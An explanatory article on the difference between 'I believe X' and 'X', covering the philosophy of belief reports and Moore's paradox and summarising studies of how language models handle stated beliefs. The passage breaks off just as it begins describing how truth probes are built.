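# "I believe X" and "X" in language models, and what truth probes read from each

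## What changes when a speaker says "I believe X" instead of "X"?

"Paris is in France" is a claim about a city. Adding "I believe that" turns it, taken literally, into a claim about the speaker, which could be true even if Paris were in Spain. Philosophers of language call the longer sentence a belief report, and they have argued about how such sentences work since Gottlob Frege raised a puzzle about them in 1892. But in conversation, someone who says "I believe the shop closes at six" is usually talking about the shop, and adds "I believe" to avoid sounding too sure. The listener has to work out whether the speaker is describing a state of mind or softening a claim about the world.

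The difference matters in research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which compute a likely continuation of a text. Each layer of a model's network computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the input. A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to tell true statements from false ones. If the input is "I believe that Paris is in Spain", a probe could pick up on at least two things: the belief report, which may well be true, and the claim embedded in it, which is false. The "I" may also refer to a user, a character in a text or the model itself. This section starts with human speakers because they are the easier case.

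### Four cases

Adding "I believe" changes a sentence's truth conditions, which are what the world must be like for the sentence to be true. Let X be "Ann is at home", and let Ben be the speaker. If Ben says "Ann is at home", his sentence is true if Ann is at home, whether or not he believes it. If he says "I believe that Ann is at home", his sentence is true if he believes it, even if Ann is out. Ann may or may not be at home, and Ben may or may not believe that she is, so there are four possible cases.

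| Is Ann at home? | Does Ben believe it? | "Ann is at home" | "I believe that Ann is at home" | If Ben makes the plain claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true | he is right, and means it |
| no | yes | false | true | an honest mistake |
| yes | no | true | false | he says a true thing he does not believe |
| no | no | false | false | ordinarily, a lie |

The two sentences have the same truth value when Ben believes a truth or fails to believe a falsehood. Their truth values differ only in the middle rows, so only those rows can be used to tell which of the two a person or an instrument is responding to.

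In both the honest mistake and the lie, Ann is out and Ben says that she is in. He may be mistaken because he saw her arrive and missed her leaving, or he may have watched her leave and be lying to cover for her. The two cases differ only in what Ben believes.

This is why truthfulness and honesty need separate definitions. Truthfulness is saying what is true. Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. The mistaken Ben is honest without being truthful, and the reverse can happen too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, by Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili, has a case with a cat. You have owned a cat for years, a friend asks whether you have any pets at home, and you reply that you have a cat. Unknown to you, thieves have emptied the house and taken the cat as well. Your reply is false, and nobody would blame you for it. Had you denied having a pet, you would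 have spoken the truth, and Pagin and Marsili count that as lying. (Some philosophers reserve "lie" for falsehoods and would call it a failed attempt. It is dishonest either way.)

Saying something true that one does not believe is not always wrong, though. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who works on testimony, describes Stella, a teacher and firm creationist. Stella knows that the evidence favours evolution, so she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Most people think a teacher should say this. Stella is not being honest by the definition above, but it would plainly be wrong to call her a liar. Honesty in this narrow sense depends only on whether a speaker's words match their beliefs, not on their motives.

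For belief reports, truth and honesty nearly coincide. If Ben says "I believe that Ann is at home", his statement is true if and only if he has that belief, and honest if and only if he thinks he has it. The two can differ only if Ben is mistaken about what he believes.

### "Believe" and "know"

What sort of meaning must "believe" have for the table to come out as it does? It can't depend only on whether the embedded claim is true. On that treatment, as Potts (2022), in *Introduction to intensionality*, points out, anyone who believed one true thing would have to believe every true thing. Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish logician, supplied the standard repair in the 1960s with possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. Potts writes it roughly as follows:

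Dox(a, w) = the set of all worlds w′ consistent with everything that a believes in w

"a believes that X" is true in w if and only if Dox(a, w) ⊆ {w′ : X is true in w′}

Ben believes that Ann is at home if she is at home in every world that could be the real one, given what he believes. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply the same clause to "Sue thinks that it's raining", which is true if and only if it is raining in every world compatible with what Sue believes.

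Potts adds a model with four worlds, the first of which is the actual world. Lisa is smart only in the second and third. The worlds that fit Lisa's beliefs are the second and third, so she wrongly believes that she is smart. The worlds that fit Bart's beliefs are the third and fourth. Lisa is smart in the third but not the fourth, so Bart believes neither that she is smart nor that she isn't.

The clause needs the subset relation. If it required only that the two sets overlap, Bart would count as believing both that Lisa is smart and that she is not. If it required the sets to be identical, Lisa could hold exactly one belief, the sum of her opinions, and could not also believe any weaker part of it.

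The clause for "know" has the same form, but it uses the worlds that fit what a person knows instead of those that fit what she believes. The actual world must be among the worlds that fit what she knows, because nobody knows a falsehood. If she knows X, then X holds in all of those worlds, so X is true. The worlds that fit what she believes may leave out the actual one, so X can be false even if she believes it. In *Intensionality*, Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020) describe the relation between worlds for "believe" as not reflexive, meaning that a world need not bear it to itself. They call attitudes whose relation is reflexive "veridical".

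Neither X nor "I believe X" entails the other. Ben can believe that Ann is at home when she is out, and she can be at home without Ben believing it.

"Know" is also factive, which means that a speaker who uses it takes the embedded claim for granted. The usual test for a factive verb is whether the claim is still taken for granted when the verb is negated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion gives the example of "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew" and "Martha doesn't regret drinking John's home brew", which both convey that she drank it. Similarly, "Ben doesn't know that Ann is at home" conveys that she is at home, but "Ben doesn't believe that Ann is at home" does not. So a speaker who says "I know X" vouches for X much as a speaker who just says "X" does. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built a large test of language models around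 this contrast between "know" and "believe".

A well-known weakness of Hintikka's clause is that it treats a claim as nothing more than the set of worlds where it is true, and every mathematical truth is true in all of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains, the clause therefore implies that anyone who believes that 2+2=4 also believes that arithmetic is incomplete, although most five-year-olds believe the first and cannot even entertain the second. Names cause a similar problem. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and denies that Clark Kent is, but they are the same man, so the two claims are true in the same worlds. The clause works well enough for everyday claims, such as that Ann is at home, but these cases show that the truth of a belief report, unlike that of the plain claim, can depend on how the believer thinks of a thing.

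### The hedging use

People who say "I believe the shop closes at six" are rarely talking about themselves. The Oxford philosopher J. O. Urmson offered an explanation in "Parenthetical Verbs" (1952). He noticed that verbs such as "believe" and "suppose" can go in different places in a sentence. Ben can say "I believe Ann is at home", "Ann is, I believe, at home" or "Ann is at home, I believe", and it makes little difference which. Urmson compared these verbs with adverbs like "probably" and "luckily". He thought speakers use them to guide the hearer in how to take the claim and how far to rely on it, not to describe anything going on in themselves.

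Simons (2007), in *Observations on embedding verbs, evidentiality, and presupposition*, extended the point to a range of verbs, including "see", "hear", "think", "discover" and "know". In this use, the embedded clause carries the main point, and the outer clause often marks where the claim comes from and how reliable it is. In one of her examples, someone asks who Louise was with last night. The reply "Henry thinks she was with Bill" answers the question about Louise and gives Henry as the source. So speakers can pass on a claim by reporting someone else's belief as well as their own.

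Suppose Carla asks Ben, "Where is Ann?" and he says, "I think she's at home." Dan, who has just left Ann at the office, says, "No, she isn't, she's at work." Dan's correction sounds natural, and Ben would probably say that he had been wrong. Dan is disputing X, the claim that Ann is at home, because Carla asked about Ann and X is the part of Ben's reply that answers her. He isn't disputing Ben's report that he thought so, which was true, and it would be bizarre to deny that report by saying "No, you don't." The hedge does let Ben defend himself by saying "I only said I thought so", which he couldn't have done after the plain claim.

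Whether a speaker is making a claim about the world or about someone's beliefs depends mostly on the question under discussion. If Carla had asked why Ben drove to Ann's house, the answer "He thinks she's at home" would be about Ben's mind, and it would still explain the drive even if Ann was at work. A plain claim can also report a belief. Someone asked what she believes may reply "There are black swans". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion, she is then reporting a belief, and what she asserts is false if she lacks that belief, even if there are black swans.

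Linguists disagree about how much "I think" changes what a sentence asserts when it is used as a hedge. Roberts, in *Parenthetically-embedded questions*, holds that "I've got enough kumquats, I think" has the same truth conditions as "I think that I've got enough kumquats", so the hedge changes only the emphasis. Joan Hooper, quoted in Koev's *Parentheticality, assertion strength, and discourse*, found two assertions in the version with "I think" at the end, the more important being the one about the kumquats. Koev's *Parentheticality, assertion strength, and polarity* disputes the common idea that the outer clause can ever be not at issue. Urmson's claim that the phrase describes nothing looks too strong. If Ben is sure that Ann is at the office and says "I think she's at home" to mislead Carla, it is natural to object that he doesn't think that, and the objection makes sense only if he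 was, among other things, reporting a belief.

### "I don't believe X", and how little belief takes

Negation creates another difference, between not believing X and believing that X is false. Write B(X) for "the speaker believes X". Strictly, "I don't believe that Ann is at home" means ¬B(X), which is true of Ben whether he thinks she is out or has no idea. B(¬X) is stronger, because it requires him to believe that she is out. In Hintikka's terms, ¬B(X) is true if Ann is out in at least one of the worlds that fit Ben's beliefs, while B(¬X) is true only if she is out in all of them. Potts's Bart satisfies ¬B(X) but not B(¬X).

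Someone who says "I don't believe Ann is at home" usually comes across as thinking that she is out, although the sentence literally denies only the belief that she is in. Linguists call this neg-raising, because the "not" seems to have moved up from the lower clause. A common explanation is that listeners assume the speaker has an opinion one way or the other, so a speaker who doesn't believe X must believe not-X. The speaker can cancel that assumption ("I don't believe she's in and I don't believe she's out, I just don't know"). "Know" doesn't work this way, since saying "I don't know that Ann is at home" doesn't suggest that the speaker knows she is out.

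The "no" rows of the table therefore combine two states of mind, believing that Ann is not at home and having no opinion. If Ben has no opinion and says that Ann is at home, he is bluffing, which is a bit different from lying.

John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in "Belief Is Weak" (2016) that believing X only requires thinking X likely, while asserting X requires a good deal more. Ordinary speech seems to support this. "I believe Ann is at home, but I'm not sure" sounds normal, whereas "Ann is at home, but I'm not sure that she is" sounds odd. The gap is wider for lotteries. Timothy Williamson observed that it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly "Your ticket did not win" based on the odds alone, however many tickets there are, but it is fine to say "I believe your ticket didn't win."

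If this is right, part of the hedging use needs no special explanation, since "I believe X" is weaker than "X" because belief is a weak state. However, some philosophers deny that the flat lottery assertion is always improper. People also use "believe" for their firmest convictions, as in a creed, so Hawthorne and his colleagues seem to describe the minimum strength of a belief rather than its typical strength. Their view does expose a gap in the definition of honesty. If Ben thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ann is at home, he may believe that she is. He then counts as honest whether he says "I believe she's at home" or just "She's at home", though he plainly claims too much if he says the second.

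### Moore's paradox

The gap between X and B(X) might suggest that a speaker who makes the plain claim keeps his own mind out of it. A puzzle that G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher, raised in the 1940s suggests otherwise. Consider:

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining."

The sentence sounds absurd when someone says it, but it is not a contradiction. It has the form X ∧ ¬B(X), which is true in the third row of the table, where X holds and the speaker doesn't believe it. Everyone is in that position about many truths.

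In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), who have also tried the paradox on language models, list similar cases that make sense. I can say that it is raining and that *you* don't believe it, or that it rained yesterday and that I did not believe it then. I can also suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is raining and that I don't believe it. Reading aloud removes the absurdity too. If a teacher hands Robin a worksheet with "It is raining" on it, Robin can read out the line and add that she doesn't believe it without puzzling anyone.

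Moore's explanation was that someone who asserts something implies that he believes it, although the assertion isn't about his beliefs. In a Moorean sentence, the speaker implies with the first half what he denies with the second. The cases above support him because the clash disappears when the speaker doesn't imply and deny the same belief. In the reading case, Robin doesn't assert the first half, so she implies nothing about her own beliefs. With "you" or the past tense, the belief implied and the belief denied belong to different people or different times. This is the main reason for saying that assertion *expresses* belief, meaning that a speaker who says "X" implies what "I believe X" would state. Expressing a belief still differs from stating that one has it, because if the speaker doesn't believe X, "X" is insincere but may be true, while "I believe X" is false.

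We can reach the same point by supposing that the speaker believes the whole sentence, B(X ∧ ¬B(X)). Anyone who believes a conjunction presumably believes both halves, so B(X). But then the second half, ¬B(X), is false, which makes the whole sentence false. A speaker therefore can't believe a Moorean sentence when it is true, so she can't say it both truthfully and honestly.

Philosophers have had trouble saying what it means to "express" a belief. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish proposed that a speaker expresses a belief when she intends the hearer to take her words as a reason to think that she has it. This covers liars as well as honest speakers, but it requires every speaker to have rather sophisticated intentions. Max Black and Donald Davidson said instead that the speaker represents herself as having the belief. But an actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage also represents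 himself, in some sense, as believing it, and the audience learns nothing about what he really believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges that the relevant sense is hard to specify.

It is also uncertain whether belief is the state a speaker expresses by asserting X. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds about as bad as Moore's original sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, several philosophers, including Moore, held that a speaker who asserts X represents herself as *knowing* X. Williamson turned this into a rule: assert X only if you know X. The rule predicts that the sentence will sound odd, because to assert X ∧ ¬K(X) properly, where K(X) means "the speaker knows X", the speaker would have to know both halves. Knowing the first half makes K(X) true, but the second half can be known only if ¬K(X) is true,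 which is a contradiction.

Lackey's rival rule requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe X, and that she assert X at least partly for that reason. The rule therefore allows some assertions that the speaker doesn't believe. Zheng and colleagues describe someone on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results and watched others cross, but still steps back because she expects the glass to give way. It would not be obviously absurd for her to say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Stella could say something similar to her pupils. So it is probably best to say that assertions normally express belief, and to leave open whether the deeper requirement is knowledge or good grounds.

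### Answering "do I believe X?" by considering X

Moore's paradox concerns what a speaker conveys to others about her mind, and a parallel puzzle concerns how she finds out what she believes. Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider exactly the things you would consider if asked whether there will be one, such as armies, treaties and quarrels between governments. You reach a view on X without inspecting your mind, then put "I believe" in front of it. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because you look through the question about yourself to the question about the world.

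The observation seems right for many cases, and it fits a principle that Saul Kripke named disquotation. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief reports, a person who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Evans's speaker applies something like this principle to herself.

The procedure looks like a bad inference. Ann's coat being in the hall is evidence about Ann, and it is hard to see how it could also be evidence about Ben's mind, since X and "I believe X" are logically independent. Alex Byrne, who defends a version of Evans's view, replies that the rule "if X, believe that you believe X" is safe to follow even though its premise doesn't support its conclusion. To follow the rule, Ben must first judge that X, and in judging that X he already believes it, so his conclusion is true even if Ann is out. This reply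 seems to show that the method is reliable, but it leaves somewhat unclear why a thoughtful person should find the step reasonable.

A different objection is that considering X can change the belief one meant to report. Nishi Shah and David Velleman distinguish the question whether I *already* believe X from the question whether *to* believe X. Suppose someone is asked whether she believes that 17 times 23 is 391. She works it out and truthfully says yes, but she has only just formed the belief, so her answer is no evidence of what she believed a minute earlier. Implicit beliefs make it hard to separate existing beliefs from new ones. You most likely believed five minutes ago that there was no pink elephant in the room, although the thought had not crossed your mind.

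The method also doesn't reach every belief a person has. The woman on the skywalk considers whether it is safe, finds that it is, and would report by Evans's procedure that she believes so, but the way she walks suggests otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether her judgment or her behaviour shows what she believes, but if behaviour counts at all, looking outward can give the wrong answer. The method also gives no direct answer to someone with no view on X. Ben can study the evidence about Ann, reach no conclusion, and infer that he has no opinion, but to make that inference he has to notice something about himself.

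People can answer a question about their own beliefs by looking at the world, but to find out what someone else believes, they have to look at that person. The hedging use surely explains some of this. Perhaps "Do you think it will rain?" is usually just a polite question about rain, so people look at the sky to answer it. But "Henry thinks she was with Bill" can also be a hedge, and nobody finds out what Henry thinks by investigating where Louise was that evening.

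## Do language models respond differently to a stated belief and a stated fact?

If a user tells a chatbot "I believe that Paris is in Spain" and then asks "Do I believe that Paris is in Spain?", the correct answer is "yes", because the user's words are the chatbot's only evidence of what the user believes. Many language models nevertheless answer "no", because Paris is in France. Evans's method of looking to the world gives the wrong answer about another person's belief when that person is mistaken.

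Researchers have also tested models on the beliefs of third parties and fictional characters. Most of the 2026 studies used small and medium-sized models that anyone can download, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Two questions about one belief report

KaBLE, the test that Suzgun and colleagues built around "believe" and "know", includes two tasks that start from a stated belief in some claim p: "I believe that p. Is it true that p?" and "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answers differ only when p is false: no to the first question and yes to the second. When p is true, both answers are yes, so a model that confuses the two questions can still answer correctly. KaBLE has 500 true statements and 500 false ones, all clear-cut. One of the false statements is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule.

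The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives one average for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and another for GPT-4o and later models.

| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true claims | 91.1% | 84.8% |
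| Accuracy in verifying false claims | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, "I believe that..." | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, "Mary believes that..." | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The last two rows compare how often models acknowledged false beliefs and true ones. It is unclear from the release whether the reductions are percentage points. The newer models were far better at recognising false claims, but only slightly better at acknowledging that a user believed one. According to Nature Asia, they tended to correct the user instead.

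The Mary row is evidence that the newer models have some grasp of false belief. They lost very little accuracy when the believer was Mary, although the grammar is almost the same as in the first-person sentence. They probably do worse on "I believe X" because users who say this to an assistant often want to hear if X is wrong, and training may have rewarded models for telling them. A report about Mary invites a correction less strongly. We can't tell from answers alone whether models also store the two kinds of believer differently.

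### Changing the words in front of the claim

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, asked ten open-weight models KaBLE's second question with 18 different expressions in place of "believe", such as "suppose", "am certain" and "was told". "I" again referred to the user, and the correct answer was always yes. They subtracted each model's accuracy on false claims from its accuracy on true ones. On average across the models, the difference was 28 points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models were more accurate when the claim was false.

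We would expect that reversal if models answer whether the user is right. Someone who believes X is right if X is true, and someone who seriously doubts X is right if X is false. A model that confuses "Do I doubt X?" with "Is my doubt justified?" will say yes more often when X is false. The models confirmed 69.1 percent of doubts about false claims and 54.4 percent of doubts about true ones.

The result for "vaguely remember" is harder to interpret because "remember", like "know", is normally factive, meaning that a person can remember that X only if X is true. On a strict reading, a model could therefore be right to answer "no" to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" because X is false, although Nguyen and Salim count that answer as an error. Factivity can't fully explain the large gaps, because "am certain" is not factive and its gap was nearly as wide.

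Six of the expressions had the form "I am N% confident that X", with N running from 0 to 100. For N up to 80, the five largest models had accuracy of at least 73 percent, and usually above 90, whether or not the claim was true. At 100, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5. Perhaps this is because people use "100% confident" much like "definitely", to insist on X, whereas "80% confident" plainly describes the speaker.

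The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. The table below gives the results for "believe" in seven of the ten models, and its last column gives the results with an added instruction not to check facts.

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, no fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
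| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

The Qwen models are the newest of the three families, but two of those in the table failed on about two thirds of the false claims. Lack of knowledge does not explain these failures. When Nguyen and Salim asked "Is it true that X?" after the same belief report, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B was right 89.6 percent of the time, averaged over true and false claims, compared with 64.7 percent when they asked about the user's belief. Gemma 3 4B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 62.6 percent on the question about the world and 87.6 percent on the question about the user. So a model can be good at judging claims and bad at repeating what a user has just told it, or the reverse.

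### Answering a different question

Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that models answer whether X is true when asked whether the user believes it. Some of the reasoning models wrote before answering shows this. Given the false claim about the First Crusade and the verb "suppose", Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then correctly pointed out that Muslims controlled the Holy Land and that the pope was Urban II, and answered "no" to a question about what the user believed.

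To see how common this was, they had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 pieces of written reasoning by strategy. It labelled 42.9 percent as mainly fact-checking. On false claims, answers reached through that kind of reasoning were right 25.1 percent of the time, against 75.8 percent for the rest. Some feature of the prompts might have caused both the fact-checking and the wrong answers, so they also tried changing the behaviour with instructions.

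For four positive belief verbs ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), average accuracy on false claims was 48.3 percent without extra instructions. Telling the models to check facts first lowered it to 37.2 percent, and telling them that fact-checking was not their job raised it to 80.7 percent. A neutral instruction, that they might or might not check facts, raised it to 56.8 percent, which is a little surprising because the models could already do either. All three instructions also mentioned that the question was about "the user's stated belief". That reminder probably helped, but it can't be the only influence, because accuracy still fell when the models were told to check facts.

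The scoring is weak because the correct answer is always "yes", so accuracy on this task is just the rate at which a model says yes. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options and found much the same pattern, so the models weren't just picking the first option. But shuffling the options can't rule out that the instruction made models more likely to say yes to any question. Nguyen and Salim suggested a question that would help, "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", but did not test it.

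Their experiment with attention has a better control. In these models, each token draws information from earlier tokens, and attention weights determine how much it draws from each. Just before answering a question about a false claim, all ten models gave the claim more attention weight when they went on to answer incorrectly than when they answered correctly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, and claim length didn't account for it.

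Nguyen and Salim then reduced that weight while the model wrote its answer. A network computes attention weights from raw scores by the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to its score. They changed the score s from each answer token to each claim token to

s′ = s + α, with α < 0

At α = −2, this multiplies the claim's share by e⁻², or about 0.14, before the network rescales the weights to add up to one. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent. Accuracy on the control question, "Is it true that X?", fell only from 83 to 80 percent. The correct answer to that question for a false claim is "no", so a general bias toward "yes" would have lowered accuracy much more.

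The intervention clearly helped only that one model. Eight of the others changed by about a point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got slightly worse on both questions. These failures are weak evidence against the diagnosis, because the intervention doesn't change how the model processes the prompt. By the time the answer begins, other tokens in the prompt may already carry the information that the claim is false. Still, the causal evidence from attention comes from one model, and most of the support for task confusion comes from the instructions.

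The larger models seem to fail at "Do I believe X?" mostly because they misread the question. Several of them got every false belief right once the instruction made the question clear, which would be hard to explain if they couldn't represent the difference between a belief and a fact at all. Misreading alone doesn't explain the result for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which confirmed only 41 percent of *true* beliefs. It would have said yes to those if it had checked the facts correctly.

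People use "I believe X" more often to hedge the claim that X than to report a belief, which helps explain why a model misreads the phrase and checks whether X is true. In this case, though, the question that follows rules out the hedging use.

### False claims from a user's brother

KaBLE shows how the truth of a claim affects what models report about a belief. A belief report could also lead a model to accept a false claim. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with EoBench, a set of 3,462 false claims about the world, each in 19 wordings. The belief reports were all in the third person, as in "My brother believes the capital of France is London." Other wordings included plain statements, instructions to remember the claim, appeals to an authority and baby talk.

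After each one, the researchers asked two questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" A model that answered no and then yes had followed the context. One that answered yes and then no had stuck to what it learned in training. Writing C and M for the number of times a model did each, the measure was

context-following rate = C / (C + M)

They asked both questions because some models tend to answer no whatever the question is. They also left out any fact that a model got wrong before it was given the false claim, and they excluded two of the 18 models because those two got too few of the facts right.

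Du and colleagues ranked the 19 wordings by this rate for each of the remaining 16 models and compared each wording's average rank with what random orderings would give. Belief reports ranked significantly lower than chance, as did questions, counterfactuals and weak claims with words like "might". Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" ranked significantly higher, along with baby talk, formal language and appeals to authority. The plain false claim's rank did not differ significantly from chance.

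The low rank of belief reports is mostly desirable. The user's brother believing something doesn't make it true, so his belief shouldn't change a model's answer about France. "Remember that X" presents X as an established fact, so a listener who trusts the speaker has to accept it.

It is less certain that the word "believes" produced the effect. The believers were people such as a neighbour, a dentist or a taxi driver, whereas the appeals to authority named sources like the World Factbook. A dentist has no special expertise in capital cities, so the models may have been responding to the source rather than the verb. None of the 19 types was "I believe X", so the study gives no direct evidence about how models respond when users state their own beliefs.

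A model could also do well on EoBench by ignoring what the user wrote and answering every question from memory, since it would then never accept that London is the capital of France. But it would fail KaBLE's question about what the user believes. To do well on both, a model has to keep track of the user's belief without treating it as true.

### "Thinks" in stories about false beliefs

A belief verb can make models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character in a story. Psychologists have long tested children with stories like this one, in which John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. In the false-belief version, John is away during the move, so he should still think the book is in the box. In the true-belief version, he watches the move, so he should think it is in the basket.

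Two 2026 studies gave language models the same 192 passages, all variations on 12 such stories. Each passage stops partway through its last sentence, which is either "John thinks the book is in the..." or something like "John looks for the book in the...", and the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model reached 74.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 83 percent for people.

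The choice of verb had its own effect. On average, models favoured the object's old location more with "thinks" than in the version about looking for it. People showed the same effect, at a size almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports a matching pattern in 17 models, whose answers improved with "thinks" in false-belief stories and worsened in true-belief ones. A shift towards the old location would produce this pattern, because the old location is the right answer only when John missed the move.

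The studies differ on whether the effect of "thinks" depends on model size. Trott and colleagues found a stronger effect in larger models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that "thinks" improved overall accuracy by about the same amount at every size, although larger models also did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. These results may be compatible, because the first study measured how much "thinks" shifted models towards the old location, while the second measured accuracy over both kinds of story, and that shift raises accuracy on false-belief stories but lowers it on true-belief ones.

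Both studies suggest the same explanation, which linguists call anti-presupposition. A speaker who is sure that the book is in the basket, and that John is aware of it, would normally say that John *knows* it is there. If she says the weaker "thinks" instead, she hints that she doubts the claim or takes it to be false. In ordinary text, "thinks" must therefore often introduce mistaken beliefs, and a model could learn the association from text alone. Consistent with this, Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the pattern emerged during the initial training of one model, OLMo 2. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, partly reduced the effect across their models, but further training for reasoning strengthened it.

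However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of "thinks". Someone looking for a book may well end up where the book is, so the sentences about looking could push models towards the true location even if "thinks" had no effect. A third ending with neither cue would help separate the two effects.

Task confusion explains these results less well than it explains KaBLE's. The models were completing a sentence, so there was no question to misread, and fact-checking would have pushed them towards the book's real location. The true-belief story makes clear that John watched the move, so a model that still puts the book in the box has failed to work out what he believes. It has given more weight to the word "thinks", which is reasonable to treat as a hint that he is mistaken, than to the events of the story. People evidently take the same hint, and sometimes make the same mistake.

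### Moorean sentences

Moore's paradox can show whether a model takes account of what a speaker does in making a claim. Zheng and colleagues took 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and had a character called Robin say each one with three different endings. "But that's okay" makes a coherent sentence, "but I don't believe that" makes a Moorean one, and "but it isn't" makes a contradiction. They asked 12 models, each with reasoning switched on and off, whether what Robin said made sense.

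Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least, which is how people rank them. Claude Haiku 5.5, the only closed model, was an exception when it reasoned before answering. Rewording the second half or inserting text between the halves generally didn't make the Moorean sentences more acceptable, so the models were not just responding to a familiar string of words.

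The researchers then had Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add the rest as her own comment, which should have removed the oddness. Acceptance of the Moorean sentences rose by 53 points with reasoning and 40 without, while acceptance of the coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points. In another control, Robin added "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on her worksheet. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without, so the classroom setting alone was not enough to make a Moorean sentence acceptable.

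These are good results, but they don't show how the models reached them. A listener could reject a Moorean sentence by reasoning that no speaker in an ordinary state of mind would say it. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by asking each model two sets of questions. As a "speaker", it rated how likely Robin was to say various things, given her evidence, her beliefs and whether she was asserting or doing something else. As a "listener", it rated which of those situations she was probably in, given what she had said. If the listener reasons about the speaker, the two sets of ratings should be related by

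L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

where S(u | s) is the probability that Robin says u in situation s, P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand and L(s | u) is the listener's conclusion. If Robin would never say u in some situation, the listener should rule that situation out.

The models' ratings as speakers were mostly inconsistent with their ratings as listeners. In one situation, Robin has seen good evidence that a claim is true but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would deny the claim and would not utter the Moorean sentence. As listeners, the same models took the Moorean sentence as a sign that she was in that situation. With reasoning on, models acting as listeners accepted between 27 and 58 percent of the situations they had excluded as speakers, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2 and 34 percent.

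Some of this mismatch may come from the scoring, which reduced graded ratings to "possible" or "impossible". Someone who hears a very strange sentence has to choose the least unlikely explanation, even if few speakers in that situation would have said it. The study also has no human ratings for this part, and people's answers might not be fully consistent either.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they reached their answers another way. When asked about a Moorean sentence without any context, the models applied a rule such as "sincere assertion implies belief" and immediately answered "no" in 70 percent of the traces that Zheng and colleagues examined. Many traces mentioned Moore's paradox, but none worked out what Robin could properly assert from her evidence and beliefs. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reached its answer, but here it agrees with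 the ratings. A misread question doesn't explain the mismatch either, because in both roles the models were answering questions about Robin's state of mind.

A model that has learned a rule also has to judge when to apply it. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned the rule in every trace, and in about half of them it followed the rule and rejected what Robin said. Zheng and colleagues count those rejections as mistakes, because Robin has good grounds for saying that the skywalk is safe. Philosophers who think that people should assert only what they believe would agree with Haiku, and Haiku's own ratings of what Robin was likely to say also support rejecting the statement.

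## What does a truth probe learn from plain claims?

Many models failed KaBLE because they answered a different question from the one they were asked. A truth probe avoids this error because it uses only the model's activations, so the researcher doesn't have to ask the model anything. But it introduces another source of error, because a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and true and false examples usually differ in other ways too.

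### Building a probe

Researchers start with claims that are clearly true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used 1,496 claims about cities, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", along with claims about Spanish words and about which of two numbers is larger. They ran each claim through LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the layer 13 activations at the final full stop. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence.

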